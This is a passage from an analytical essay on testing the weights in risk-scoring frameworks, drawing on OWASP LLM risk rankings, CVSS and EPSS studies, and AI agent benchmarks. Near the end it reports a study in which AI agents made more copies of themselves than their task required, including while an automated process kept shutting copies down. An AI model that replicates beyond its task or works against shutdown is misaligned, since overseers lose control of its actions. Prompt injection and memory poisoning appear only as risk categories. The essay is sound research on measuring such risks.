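| Top 10 list, rank-reciprocal | 0.34 |

A panel could find support for almost any weight in this range that it had already settled on. The match is a real test only if the panel chooses the source and method before calculating, and accepts the result even if it differs from the panel's weight.

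To support the weights, a taxonomy's evidence would have to be new to the panel and relevant to what the weights mean. People often assume relevance without checking. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compares the flaws in code written by several AI models and sorts them into the categories of OWASP's 2021 list for web applications, a step it describes as connecting the flaws with "the current real risk of exploitation in the wild". Sorting a flaw into a category shows what kind of flaw it is, but not whether attackers are currently exploiting flaws like it. Showing that would require recent attack data, which a list from 2021 can't contain.

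### What taxonomies can test

Taxonomies are good evidence about coverage, because they can expose categories that a framework has left out.

A comparison with a threat taxonomy has to start from that taxonomy's categories. Galdon Clavell and colleagues explain that listing one's own categories and finding a match for each can't reveal a gap, because a missing category never appears on the list. So they also took the twelve risk areas in NIST's generative AI profile and looked for each one in their own taxonomy. It covered seven directly and four partly, but had no category for intellectual property, which they reported as a gap instead of claiming a weak match.

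In the running example, the panel's three categories leave out discrimination, environmental harm and overreliance on AI, all of which are in the MIT repository. The panel would have to add them or explain why each deserves a weight of zero. Zero might be justified if, for example, the system only sorts spare parts in a warehouse. But the taxonomy can't show whether a missing category deserves a weight of 0.02 or 0.20.

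One taxonomy is rarely enough for this check, because most are incomplete. The documents in the MIT repository each cover 8 of its 24 subdomains on average. A panel that scores AI agents should use recent taxonomies, since older ones are likely to miss the same new risks.

Taxonomies built from incidents also contain information about the world. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) traces many general AI risk taxonomies to the need to annotate incidents. According to Muhammad and colleagues, the catalogue of more than 120 vulnerabilities behind CORTEX's 29 groups also draws on real incidents, as well as on ATLAS and a database of AI vulnerabilities. A single well-documented attack shows that the probability of that kind of attack is above zero, but not how high it is.

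Researchers can also test whether people apply a taxonomy's categories consistently. In *EvoRiskBench*, Kuang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built 450 test attacks on AI agents that work with files, code and other tools. They classified each attack by where it enters, such as a web page or the agent's memory, and by its effect, such as leaking or altering data. They asked 20 people to classify 11 example scenarios without seeing the intended answers, and the majority chose the intended category for every scenario. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.90 for entry points and 0.72 for effects.

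That is good agreement, though the test was small. Only six scenarios concerned entry points, and the taxonomy has nine entry points, so at least three were probably never the right answer. Slattery and colleagues say they have not yet run a formal test of this kind with outside users of the MIT repository.

The 20 participants did not say how much any category should count, and their agreement on classification is not evidence for any particular weights. Two of them could classify every scenario identically while one gave data leakage a weight of 0.1 and the other 0.6. Any later test of the weights still requires consistent classification. If one analyst classifies a stolen customer database as misuse and another classifies it as data leakage, the same incidents will support different weights.

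## Testing weights against recorded incidents and outcomes

Once analysts have classified enough incidents, they can compare expert judgments about AI risks with what has gone wrong. Lambros and Wilson (2026) did this for OWASP's list of language model risks in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Kyriakos Lambros co-leads the Top 10 project and Steve Wilson founded it, but their analysis is not an official OWASP document. They wanted to check the expert vote because practitioners may favour risks they have read about recently or that ranked high on the previous list.

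### How the OWASP analysis worked

About 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks for importance, and the risks' median ranks formed the expert ranking. Ten of the risks were on the 2025 list, six were new candidates, and OWASP had folded the other four into broader entries.

The incident ranking came from 6,639 labelled records. Of these, 6,297 came from three databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC, the repository of AI harms that Vei and colleagues also used. Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) assigned each record to a risk.

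The models made mistakes, so Lambros and Wilson estimated two rates for each risk. Precision is the share of records labelled with a risk that really belong to it. Recall is the share of the records belonging to a risk that the models found. A rough correction is

true count ≈ labelled count × precision ÷ recall

Precision was 93% for prompt injection but 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses, which are flaws in how AI systems store and search text as numbers. If the models gave that label to 100 records, about 13 of those labels would be correct. If recall were 50%, the true count would be about 26. Low precision lowers the estimate and only low recall raises it, although Lambros and Wilson write that low precision leads to "large upward corrections". Their full model is Bayesian and gives a range of plausible rates for each risk, which they convert into a range of ranks.

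The correction is much weaker for the AIAAIC records. Nobody checked the precision of their labels, and nobody measured recall for 16 of the 20 risks. The model assumes an average precision of 50% and, for those 16 risks, a recall of about 1%. Each labelled record then stands for about 50 true ones by the rough formula, so a few news stories could move a risk far up the ranking.

### Where the experts and the incidents disagree

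Agreement between the two rankings was 0.20 on weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less than large disagreements. The 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to moderate. The table shows the five largest gaps, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Expert rank | Incident rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
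| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| MCP tool exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponized use of language models | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

Prompt injection and misinformation are the only risks whose intervals in the two rankings don't overlap. If a framework took its weights from the rankings, using rank-sum weighting over the 20 risks, the expert vote would give prompt injection 2.5 times the weight of misinformation, while the incidents would give misinformation 2.1 times the weight of prompt injection. The rankings agree on some risks, such as the disclosure of sensitive information, which is near the top of both.

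Misinformation's high rank among the incidents is doubtful. Many of the records labeled misinformation are AIAAIC reports about deepfakes, where the error correction is weakest. A deepfake video spreading political lies could also count as weaponized use, or as an attack that gets past safeguards through images or sound. Lambros and Wilson found that human reviewers struggled to separate these categories too. The widest gap between the expert and incident rankings therefore depends on some of the least reliable labels.

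Three of the 20 risks had no usable incident rank: data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption (running up a system's computing costs). Almost all their records came from one kind of source, which left nothing to check them against. Kappa therefore covers only the other 17 risks.

### The claim that the expert ranking is robust

Despite the weak agreement, Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking "robust", because four other classifiers and a check against human labels "do not move it". Under rules they set in advance, another classifier had to beat the existing one on balanced accuracy, which averages recall across the categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The existing classifier scored 0.863, and the others scored between 0.691 and 0.744. The existing classifier's incident ranking also had a rank correlation of 0.918 with one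 based on human labels for 1,200 records.

None of these calculations uses the 29 practitioners' ranking of the 20 risks, so the test can't show that the experts are right. It suggests that the incident ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of classifier, which makes a poor classifier a less likely explanation for the disagreement with the experts.

Even this narrower finding has problems. Three of the four challengers are the same models that originally labelled the records, and all four date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models might do better. Lambros and Wilson also describe the existing classifier inconsistently. They report that its three models assigned 2,394 records to none of the 20 risks, but also that it assigns every record to a risk.

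The human labels all came from one reviewer, the project's author, who first labelled each record without seeing the models' answers, then looked at them and made a final decision. The first labels differed from the models' consensus on about 900 of the 1,200 records (75%), but the final labels differed on only 553, so the reviewer switched to the models' answer on about 350 records after seeing it. Some of those changes probably corrected mistakes, but they also make the human labels less independent of the classifiers they are supposed to test. Lambros and Wilson call the single reviewer their central limitation, and they have published all 1,200 sets of labels for others to check.

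In a separate, less encouraging check, they classified 46 agent incidents collected by another OWASP group but reproduced only 26% of that group's labels.

### The weight on the experts

The final ranking gives the expert vote a weight of 0.75 and the incident data a weight of 0.25. Experts set these weights too, deciding how much each source of evidence counts just as a panel's organiser decides how much each expert counts.

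The real blend uses scores, but ranks are enough to show how much the split matters. A lower result means a more serious risk. With a weight of 0.75 on the vote, prompt injection gets 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75 and misinformation gets 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 2 = 10.25. If the weight on the vote fell below about 0.45, misinformation would rank as more serious than prompt injection.

Lambros and Wilson say the expert vote should count for more than the incident data because the list is meant to express practitioners' consensus. They also say the data misses some risks more than others, covers only incidents that reach public databases, and matches the experts' votes only weakly. The gaps are a good reason to give the data less weight, but the weak match isn't, because we would also expect it if the experts were wrong.

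The vote alone determines where the three risks without a usable incident rank fall in the blend. One of them, data and model poisoning, is in the top five. The list OWASP eventually published has broadly the same order as the blend, but this adds little support because the vote makes up most of the blend.

### Why incident counts are an imperfect criterion

Even perfect incident records would not be enough to test most weights. Suppose the probabilities and losses behind the panel's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are exactly right, and 1,000 systems that score 10 in every category run for a year. The reporting rates in the table are invented, but companies plausibly report leaks most often, since the law often requires them to.

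| | Misuse | Data leakage | System failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 200 | 400 |
| Share of incidents | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Reporting rate | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 180 | 40 |
| Share of records | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Share of total loss | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

An analyst who compared the panel's weights with the records would conclude that misuse should have a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.5. A complete count of incidents would give almost the same weight, 0.03, because it does not account for one case of misuse doing 50 times as much damage as one failure. To test the weights, the analyst would need the loss from each incident and an estimate of how many incidents go unreported.

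The OWASP analysis has the same problem because its survey measured judgments of importance, while its records measure how often something appears in a database. About 95% of those records come from vulnerability databases, which list flaws that people have found, whether or not attackers have used them. The incident ranking therefore partly reflects what security researchers look for and publish.

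Records also lag behind new threats. Experts ranked persistent memory poisoning (planting false information in what an agent remembers between sessions) fourth and attacks through MCP tools seventh, but there are almost no public incidents of either. Lambros and Wilson argue that expert judgement should count for more in such cases, because a list meant to warn people should include threats before there are many victims. That is sensible for a warning list, but a panel that always trusts its experts when records are scarce needs to set a date after which a lack of incidents would count against their judgement. Otherwise, a threat that never materialises could keep its high rank indefinitely.

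Lambros and Wilson attribute the low incident rank of prompt injection to defences, which also reduce incident counts. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and safeguards stop 99% of them, leaving 10 incidents. An insurer forecasting next year's claims should use the 10 incidents if the safeguards will stay in place, but a company deciding whether to keep paying for them needs to know about the 1,000 attempts. The explanation is plausible, but the incident count would also be low if experts had overrated the threat. Records of blocked attempts, or a comparison of well-defended and poorly defended systems, could help distinguish the two explanations.

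### CVSS tested against its own experts

Software security has a longer history of testing scores, and much more data. Researchers have tested CVSS against both its maintainers' opinions and real attacks, with very different results.

The equation in version 3 of CVSS was hard to defend because it included a term raised to the 15th power and its designers never published a justification for its form. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) tested for NIST whether the equation matched what its designers believed. They asked 12 experts from the group that maintains CVSS to compare the severity of the 66 combinations of ratings that cover 90% of the flaws in the NVD. They merged the answers into one ordering by voting, then looked for the set of scores that fitted this ordering and was closest to the official scores.

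The official scores were off by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. Of the 66 combinations, 65 fell in the right severity level, and the other missed its level by 0.2 points. The CVSS specification had allowed for an error of 0.5. The method somewhat favors the official scores, because many sets of scores would fit the experts' ordering and the researchers used the closest one they could find. They also did not test 2,430 other combinations.

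This test was useful because the equation could have failed it. An AI risk panel could run a similar test by ranking some example systems directly and checking whether its formula gives the same order. But if CVSS's maintainers are wrong about which flaws are severe, an equation that matches their opinions will be wrong in the same way. The test also did not check the ratings that go into the equation, and analysts sometimes rate the same flaw differently. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) examines this problem.

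### CVSS tested against attacks

*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) tested CVSS scores against recorded attacks. Allodi and Massacci used data published by the security company Symantec on 1,277 flaws that attackers had exploited. They borrowed a method from the research that linked smoking to lung cancer. They drew samples of flaws from the NVD that resembled the exploited ones in technical impact, then checked whether a high CVSS score went with exploitation.

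In a typical sample, attackers had exploited 48 of the 960 flaws that scored 6 or more (5%) and 4 of the 289 that scored less (1.4%). Fixing every flaw that scored 6 or more would have covered about 92% of the exploited flaws, but also 76% of the flaws that nobody exploited. Allodi and Massacci called the policy's benefit negligible because the two groups' risks differ by less than four percentage points. The higher-scoring flaws were still about 3.6 times as likely to be exploited, so the score did help predict exploitation, but far too weakly to set priorities by itself.

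It was much more informative to know whether criminals were selling a tool to exploit the flaw. Attackers had exploited 82% of the flaws with such a tool for sale and a CVSS score of 6 or more. However, Symantec's data mostly covers mass attacks, so these results may not apply to attacks on a particular target.

Allodi and Massacci point out that official US guidance told organisations to use CVSS scores when deciding what to fix first. Their results count against that use, but they don't show that CVSS gets severity wrong. Its defenders can fairly reply that the score measures severity and was never meant to predict attacks.

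### Learning weights from attacks

FIRST, which maintains CVSS, also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A machine learning model estimates the weights from records of past attacks, although experts help choose its inputs. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which used 1,477 inputs, including the CVSS ratings, the age of the flaw and whether anyone had published code to exploit it.

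Researchers trained EPSS on data up to October 2022, made predictions on 1 December, and compared them with the attacks that sensors around the world detected over the next 30 days. On a measure where 1 is perfect, EPSS scored 0.78 and CVSS scored 0.051. Random guessing would have scored about 0.04, because attackers targeted about 4% of all published flaws that month.

The practical difference is how many flaws an organisation has to fix. The 2025 figures in the table come from *Introducing EPSS v4*, published by Empirical Security, which now builds the model.

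| Rule | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws covered |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more, 2022 | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| EPSS v3 of 0.088 or more, 2022 | 7.3% | 82% |
| CVSS of 7 or more, 2025 | 50.7% | 74.6% |
| EPSS v4, 2025 | 6% | about the same |

EPSS's developers produced these figures, and outside researchers have had mixed results. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,226 flaws in the US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Only 19.9% had reached an EPSS score of 0.5 before they were listed, and 22.4% had no score. The researchers conclude that EPSS is unreliable on its own.

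The missing scores are a weakness, but 0.5 is a harsh threshold for rare events. If attackers exploit 4% of flaws in a month, a flaw with a 20% chance of being exploited has five times the average risk and is well worth fixing, yet it would count as a failure here. CVSS did better on 13 exploited Microsoft flaws, rating 12 of them above 7, but it also gave high scores to a large share of the flaws with no known exploitation.

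In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) compared EPSS and CVSS more fairly. They used each score to select the same number of flaws, 5% of the total, with only the information available 30 days after publication. They then counted how many of the selected flaws entered the KEV catalogue in the following 180 days. For flaws published from mid-March to December 2025, the EPSS selection included 16 of the 40 that entered the catalogue, and the CVSS selection included 5. A random selection would have included about 2. For the first quarter of 2026, the CVSS selection included 4 of 11 and the EPSS selection included 3.

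Much of the uncertainty about CVSS comes from ties. So many flaws scored 9.8 that the researchers filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the 2025 list using their tie-breaking rule, which put the earliest published flaws first. Under other tie-breaking rules, CVSS could have caught between 3 and 9 flaws in 2025, still fewer than EPSS. In early 2026 it could have caught between 1 and 5, which could reverse the result. Both scores missed more than half of the flaws that later entered the catalogue.

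Both systems have changed since these tests. CVSS 4.0 replaced the equation with the expert ranking of 270 groups, so the NIST results don't apply to it. Martinuz and Ceravolo also report that NIST said in April 2026 it would stop routinely adding its own CVSS score when the organisation that registered a flaw had supplied one. EPSS moved to version 5 on 15 June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, version 5 scored 0.633 on data where version 4 scored 0.514 and random guessing would score about 0.025.

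EPSS shows that records can replace expert-set weights when the event is common and sensors can detect it. Empirical Security collects evidence of attacks on about 12,000 different flaws every month, nearly twice the number of labelled records in the OWASP analysis. But EPSS predicts only whether someone will exploit a flaw, not how much damage that would do, so an organisation that wants to rank flaws by expected loss needs a separate estimate of the damage.

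### Catastrophes with no record

The worst AI risks have no recorded outcomes from which to learn weights. Suppose the panel adds a fourth category, catastrophe, with a loss of 10,000, compared with 50 for one case of misuse. The products of probability and loss for the other three categories add up to 2.0. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 for a system at the top of the scale, its product is 10 and its weight is 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, its weight is 0.05. A weight estimated from an incident database with no catastrophes would be zero.

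Waiting for enough data would take too long. If 200 such systems went a year without a catastrophe, the evidence would favour the lower probability by only 1.2 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 15 years, by which time the systems would be completely different. The calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, but many run on the same few models and could fail together.

For risks to the whole world, there is only one case to observe. The experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues put the probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5% on average. Suppose a sceptic puts it at 1%. If the five years pass without a catastrophe, the odds shift towards the sceptic by a factor of about 1.3 (0.99/0.785). A catastrophe would be strong evidence against the sceptic, but it would come too late to be of much use.

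**Near misses** provide more data because a catastrophe usually takes several steps, and the early ones happen more often. Suppose a company records 1,000 attempts to get a model's help with a weapon. The model gives useful help in 50 of them, but nobody carries out an attack. The company has a good estimate for the first step, 5%. Since none of the 50 led to an attack, the success rate for the remaining steps could still be as high as 6%. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the chance of an attack per attempt, the same limit that follows from seeing no attacks in 1,000 attempts. The near misses show how well the safeguards work, but they lower the upper limit only if the company has other evidence about the later steps.

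That evidence might come from past attacks that didn't involve AI. If 1 in 500 groups with comparable instructions had carried out an attack, the estimate would fall to 0.05 × 0.002, or 1 in 10,000. Its accuracy would then depend on whether people who get help from a model resemble those earlier groups.

Capability tests can replace some guesswork about what a model can do. If a model can't complete a necessary step even when skilled testers try hard to make it succeed, it probably adds little to the risk at that step, at least until the next model comes out. If it does complete the step, the test doesn't show how many people would try or whether they would complete the other steps. In SaferAI's cyberattack models, experts had to convert test results into probabilities of real attacks, so the estimates still depended on their judgment.

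**Short-term forecasts** are most useful for new threats that should soon start to leave a record. Suppose the experts who ranked memory poisoning fourth give an 80% chance that public databases will list at least 20 cases within a year, and a critic gives 20%. Either result would shift the odds by a factor of four in favor of whoever thought it more likely, so the experts' view of emerging threats could be tested within a year. Short-term forecasts are less useful for catastrophes, because the 2022 forecasting tournament found almost no relationship between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

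Near misses, capability tests and forecasts can all improve the probability in a catastrophe's weight, but they leave its loss untouched.

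## Whether the weights change the result

A panel that can't test its weights against outcomes can still use sensitivity analysis to check whether the weights matter. The panel changes the weights and sees how far the scores, rankings or decisions change. If every reasonable set of weights leads to the same decision, the panel can make that decision without settling whether misuse should have a weight of 0.5 or 0.3.

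### Changing one weight at a time

System B leads system A by 5.3 to 5.2 under the panel's weights. Suppose the panel keeps system failure at 0.2 and moves some weight from leakage to misuse. If m is the weight on misuse, leakage has 0.8 − m. A scores four points higher than B on misuse, five lower on leakage and three lower on failure, so

A − B = 4m − 5(0.8 − m) − 3 × 0.2 = 9m − 4.6

The two systems tie when m is 4.6 ÷ 9, or about 0.511, and A is riskier when m is higher. A shift of about 0.01 therefore reverses the ranking, and no elicitation method is nearly that precise. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, switching methods changed people's top weight by much more.

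Because the weights must add to 1, raising one means lowering another, and the result can depend on which. If the panel raises the weight on failure from 0.20 to 0.26 and lowers the weight on leakage by the same amount, A moves ahead of B, 5.26 to 5.24. If it lowers the weight on misuse instead, B's lead grows from 0.10 to 0.52. An analyst who reports how the ranking responds to the weight on failure should say which other weight changed.

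Changing the weights can change how systems rank without changing the decision about any of them. Suppose the organisation gives a standard review to every system that scores between 4 and 7. If the weights on misuse and leakage each vary by up to 0.05, and the weight on failure makes up the remainder, A scores between 4.9 and 5.5 and B scores between 5.15 and 5.45, so both still get the standard review. These changes matter only if the organisation has to decide which system to review first.

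### Sampling whole sets of weights

Changing one weight at a time covers few of the possible combinations, especially with ten categories. Analysts can instead draw thousands of complete sets of weights at random, rank the systems under each set, and report how often each system comes first. With only two systems and three categories, they can use geometry to calculate those proportions exactly.

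| Sets of weights sampled | How often A ranks first |
|---|---|
| Every possible set | 25% |
| Misuse and leakage each within 0.05 of the panel's weights | 36% |
| Misuse at least as high as leakage, and leakage at least as high as failure | 67% |

Each percentage is a share of the weight sets that the analyst chose to consider, not the probability that A is riskier. Sampling every possible set treats a misuse weight of 0.05 as no less plausible than one of 0.5. The last row keeps the panel's ordering of the weights but discards its numbers. Choosing among these approaches is another expert judgment, and here it determines which system usually comes first. If B had come first in 99% of the sets under all three approaches, the panel could have stopped worrying about the weights for this comparison.

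### When different weights give similar results

Psychologists found in the 1970s that crude weights often predict almost as well as carefully chosen ones. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) called a weighted sum "improper" if its weights were not chosen to give the best predictions. Such weights might be equal, intuitive or random. The table gives correlations between predictions and actual outcomes in three of the studies he reviewed. Each figure for random weights is an average over 10,000 sets of weights with the right signs but random sizes.

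| What people tried to predict | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges in all three studies and beat weights fitted by regression in two. Dawes concluded that experts are much better at choosing what information to look at than at combining it. For a risk panel, this suggests spending more effort on the categories and scores than on making the weights precise.

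The explanation is that totals with different weights usually rise and fall together. Suppose one analyst counts misuse twice as much as leakage, and another does the reverse. If the scores in both categories are equally spread out and have a correlation of r, the correlation between the two analysts' totals is

(4 + 5r) ÷ (5 + 4r)

| Correlation between the categories | Correlation between the totals |
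|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |
| −0.9 | −0.36 |

When systems that score high on misuse also tend to score high on leakage, the two analysts will rank most systems similarly. When the two scores have a strong negative correlation, the analysts' rankings can be unrelated or even tend to run in opposite orders.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, proved a version of the equal-weights result. If the best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, replacing them all with 0.5 reduces predictive accuracy only slightly on average. He assumed that every variable points in the right direction and that the variables are positively correlated, which most analysts would accept.

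The proof also uses a range in which no category deserves more than three times the weight of another. The catastrophe category in the previous section doesn't fit that limit. Its weight was 0.83 or 0.05, depending on a probability that nobody can measure well, and equal weights would be badly wrong if the correct weight were 0.83.

In *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, McClelland (1978) argued that real decisions usually involve negatively correlated attributes. If one option is best on every attribute, any positive weights will select it. Choices are hard when each option is better at something, and the attributes of such options tend to be negatively correlated. In one of his cases, with a correlation of −0.93 and true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights explain only about 12% of the variation in the totals calculated with the true weights.

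Dawes and McClelland both used the Denver police's choice of handgun bullets as an example. Dawes presented it as a success for equal weights, which had identified a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the existing one and injured them less. McClelland pointed out that stopping power and low risk of injury had a correlation of −0.98 across the bullets. Dawes acknowledged that any weighting rule would have picked one of eight bullets that no other bullet beat on both measures, but the choice among those eight still depended on the weights.

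Systems A and B present the same difficulty, because A is worse on misuse while B is worse on leakage and failure. An organisation ranking 200 systems may find that the overall order barely changes with the weights, since many systems are worse than others on every risk. The weights can still change the order of closely ranked systems near the top of the list.

### Nominal weight and real influence

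The equal-weights results apply to scores that analysts have standardised so that every category has the same spread. Most risk frameworks only put their categories on a common scale, such as 0 to 10, which can leave them with very different spreads. A category's influence on the ranking depends on its spread as well as its weight.

Suppose the panel scores 50 systems and the scores in each category have the standard deviations shown in the table. If the categories are uncorrelated, each one's share of the variance in the total score is proportional to the square of the product of its weight and standard deviation.

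| Category | Weight | Standard deviation of scores | Share of variance in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.5 | 0.6 | 9% |
| Data leakage | 0.3 | 3.0 | 82% |
| System failure | 0.2 | 1.5 | 9% |

Misuse has half the weight, but leakage accounts for most of the differences between systems, because nearly all of them have similar misuse scores.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, studied this gap between weight and influence in published indices. They imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If publication scores have seven times the variance of the other two and all three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78% of the variance in the total and the others for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of the others, but the three shares must add up to 100%.)

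Standardising the scores doesn't fully solve the dean's problem. If teaching and administrative work correlate at 0.7 with each other and not at all with publications, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications. By this measure, publications count for about a third as much as teaching, despite the equal weights.

Real indices have the same problem. The United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index gave life expectancy and income each three times the weight of school enrolment. Paruolo and colleagues estimated that holding any one of the index's four indicators fixed would reduce its variance by an average of 78% to 84%, depending on the indicator. The figures were similar because the indicators were strongly correlated and ranked countries in much the same way. They called the weights "little more than cosmetic". In a sustainability index, two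 components with equal weights had influences of 67% and 9%.

Developers can't always fix this by adjusting the weights. For most of the indices Paruolo and colleagues examined, matching each indicator's influence to its stated importance would have required some negative weights, so a better score on some indicators would have lowered a country's total.

A criterion's influence on the ranking can reasonably differ from its weight. If the panel's weights are meant to estimate expected loss, leakage should dominate the ranking when systems differ mainly in leakage. Standardising the scores would then make the estimate worse, because a score of 10 would no longer stand for a fixed probability and loss. But the panel would still mislead people if it told them that misuse determines half of the ranking.

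### The Skill Agentic Risk Score

Some developers of AI risk scores have tested their own weights. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, score "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that people download to give AI agents new abilities. A language model reads each skill and rates it from 0 to 3 on five dimensions. The Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) combines the ratings:

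SARS = (2·I + 1.5·D + 1.5·P + 2·S + 2·C) ÷ 2.7

I is how easily outside text can take over the skill's instructions, D is the sensitivity of the data it handles, P is how permanent its actions are, S is how far harm could spread, and C is how much more dangerous the skill becomes when an agent combines it with others. Dividing by 2.7 puts the score on a scale from 0 to 10.

Hossain and colleagues call the weights a design choice. They gave a weight of 2 to the dimensions that ordinary code scanners are least able to detect, and 1.5 to the two that overlap with CVSS. This supports using SARS alongside CVSS, but it doesn't show that a point on I represents more harm than a point on D.

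To test the weights, they took the average ratings of skills that poison an agent's memory: 2.11, 1.56, 2.11, 2.00 and 2.11. These ratings give a score of 6.65 with the SARS weights and 6.59 with equal weights. They also report that one desktop-control skill scores 8.0 with either set of weights.

The first test could hardly have failed, because the five ratings are nearly equal. A skill rated exactly 2 on every dimension would score 6.67 under any weights. Skills with uneven ratings are a better test.

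| Ratings (I, D, P, S, C) | SARS weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0, 3, 3 | 6.67 | 6.00 |
| 1, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 6.30 | 6.67 |
| 0, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 3.33 | 4.00 |

The first skill outranks the second with the SARS weights, but the order reverses with equal weights. The third might be a skill with fixed instructions that permanently deletes one user's health records. Its rating goes from Low to Medium because its score crosses the boundary at 4.0.

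Such reversals are rare. The five ratings can form 1,024 combinations, and switching to equal weights reverses the order of fewer than 1 in 500 pairs of them. This is mainly because the SARS weights are already close to equal. Each is 0.22 or 0.17 of the total, compared with 0.20 under equal weights.

Hossain and colleagues argue that the ranking is robust because the dimensions are positively correlated across malicious skills. Their averages for seven types of malicious skill support this, since the types keep the same order under equal weights. Even if data sensitivity gets half the total weight, only two neighbouring pairs swap places, one of them by a margin of about 0.01.

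However, the averages don't show how strongly the ratings correlate across individual skills, and the argument covers only malicious skills. A marketplace also contains legitimate ones, such as a backup tool that handles very sensitive data but follows fixed instructions.

The correlation could also come partly from the rater. One language model rates all five dimensions of a skill in a single evaluation, so a general impression that the skill is dangerous could raise every rating, as probably happened in the 1934 study of schoolchildren. The ranking would then be stable because the ratings contain little separate information about each dimension.

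The choice of rater affects SARS scores far more than the choice between these two sets of weights. Switching to equal weights can change a score by at most 0.67. On the same labelled set of skills, the average score ranged from 1.74 with one language model as the rater to 5.57 with another.

### A weight test for self-replication risk

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, drew a stronger conclusion from a similar test. They put AI agents in charge of an online service and watched whether the agents made more copies of themselves than the task required. In one scenario, demand for the service rose sharply. In the other, an automated process kept shutting copies down. They tested 21 models, with ten trials per scenario, and calculated

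risk = R × (α·F + β·N)

R is the share of trials in which the agent copied itself, and F is the share in which it made too many copies. An S-shaped curve converts the total number of copies to N, a number between 0 and 1. The default weights α and β are both 0.5.

They recalculated the scores of five models with two other pairs of weights. The table shows the results for the first scenario. It also includes GPT-4o, which was in the study but not in the weight test. GPT-4o's first two scores were calculated with the same formula.

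| Model | Trials with too many copies | Total copies | α = 0.3, β = 0.7 | α = 0.4, β = 0.6 | α = 0.5, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 66 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32b (thinking) | 80% | 38 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 60% | 32 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8b (thinking) | 50% | 27 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 20 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o (added) | 10% | 38 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

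The order of the original five never changes in either scenario. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequency and severity, measured by F and N, are "essential and complementary dimensions of risk".

The stable order doesn't support that conclusion. Among the five models, those that overshoot more often also make more copies in total. Dropping either F or N from the formula would leave the five in the same order, except for some ties. The test would therefore have given the same result if one of the two measures had been redundant.

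Testing whether both measures matter requires models that the two rank differently, such as GPT-4o. It made too many copies in only one of ten trials, but that trial produced at least 11 of its 38 copies. It ranks above Qwen3-8b when severity has a weight of 0.7 and below it when the weights are equal. Which model is riskier depends on whether one large burst of copying is worse than frequent small excesses, and the stable ranking of the other five models doesn't show which pattern is worse.

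The test also left the S-shaped curve unchanged. The published scores imply that, in the first scenario, 20 copies give an N of about 0.1 and 27 copies give nearly 1. Seven extra copies over ten trials therefore move N across most of its range, while going from 27 copies to 66 barely changes it. A gentler curve would change how much severity matters even if β stayed the same.

### Stable rankings and correct weights

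Suppose the panel adds a system C, which scores 9 on misuse, 8 on leakage and 7 on failure. C is worse than A and B in every category, so it ranks first under any positive weights. The organisation can start work on C without resolving the argument about misuse. But C's rank doesn't support the panel's weight of 0.5 over the critic's 0.3, because C ranks first under both. It would also rank first under the weights of the expert who reversed every comparison.

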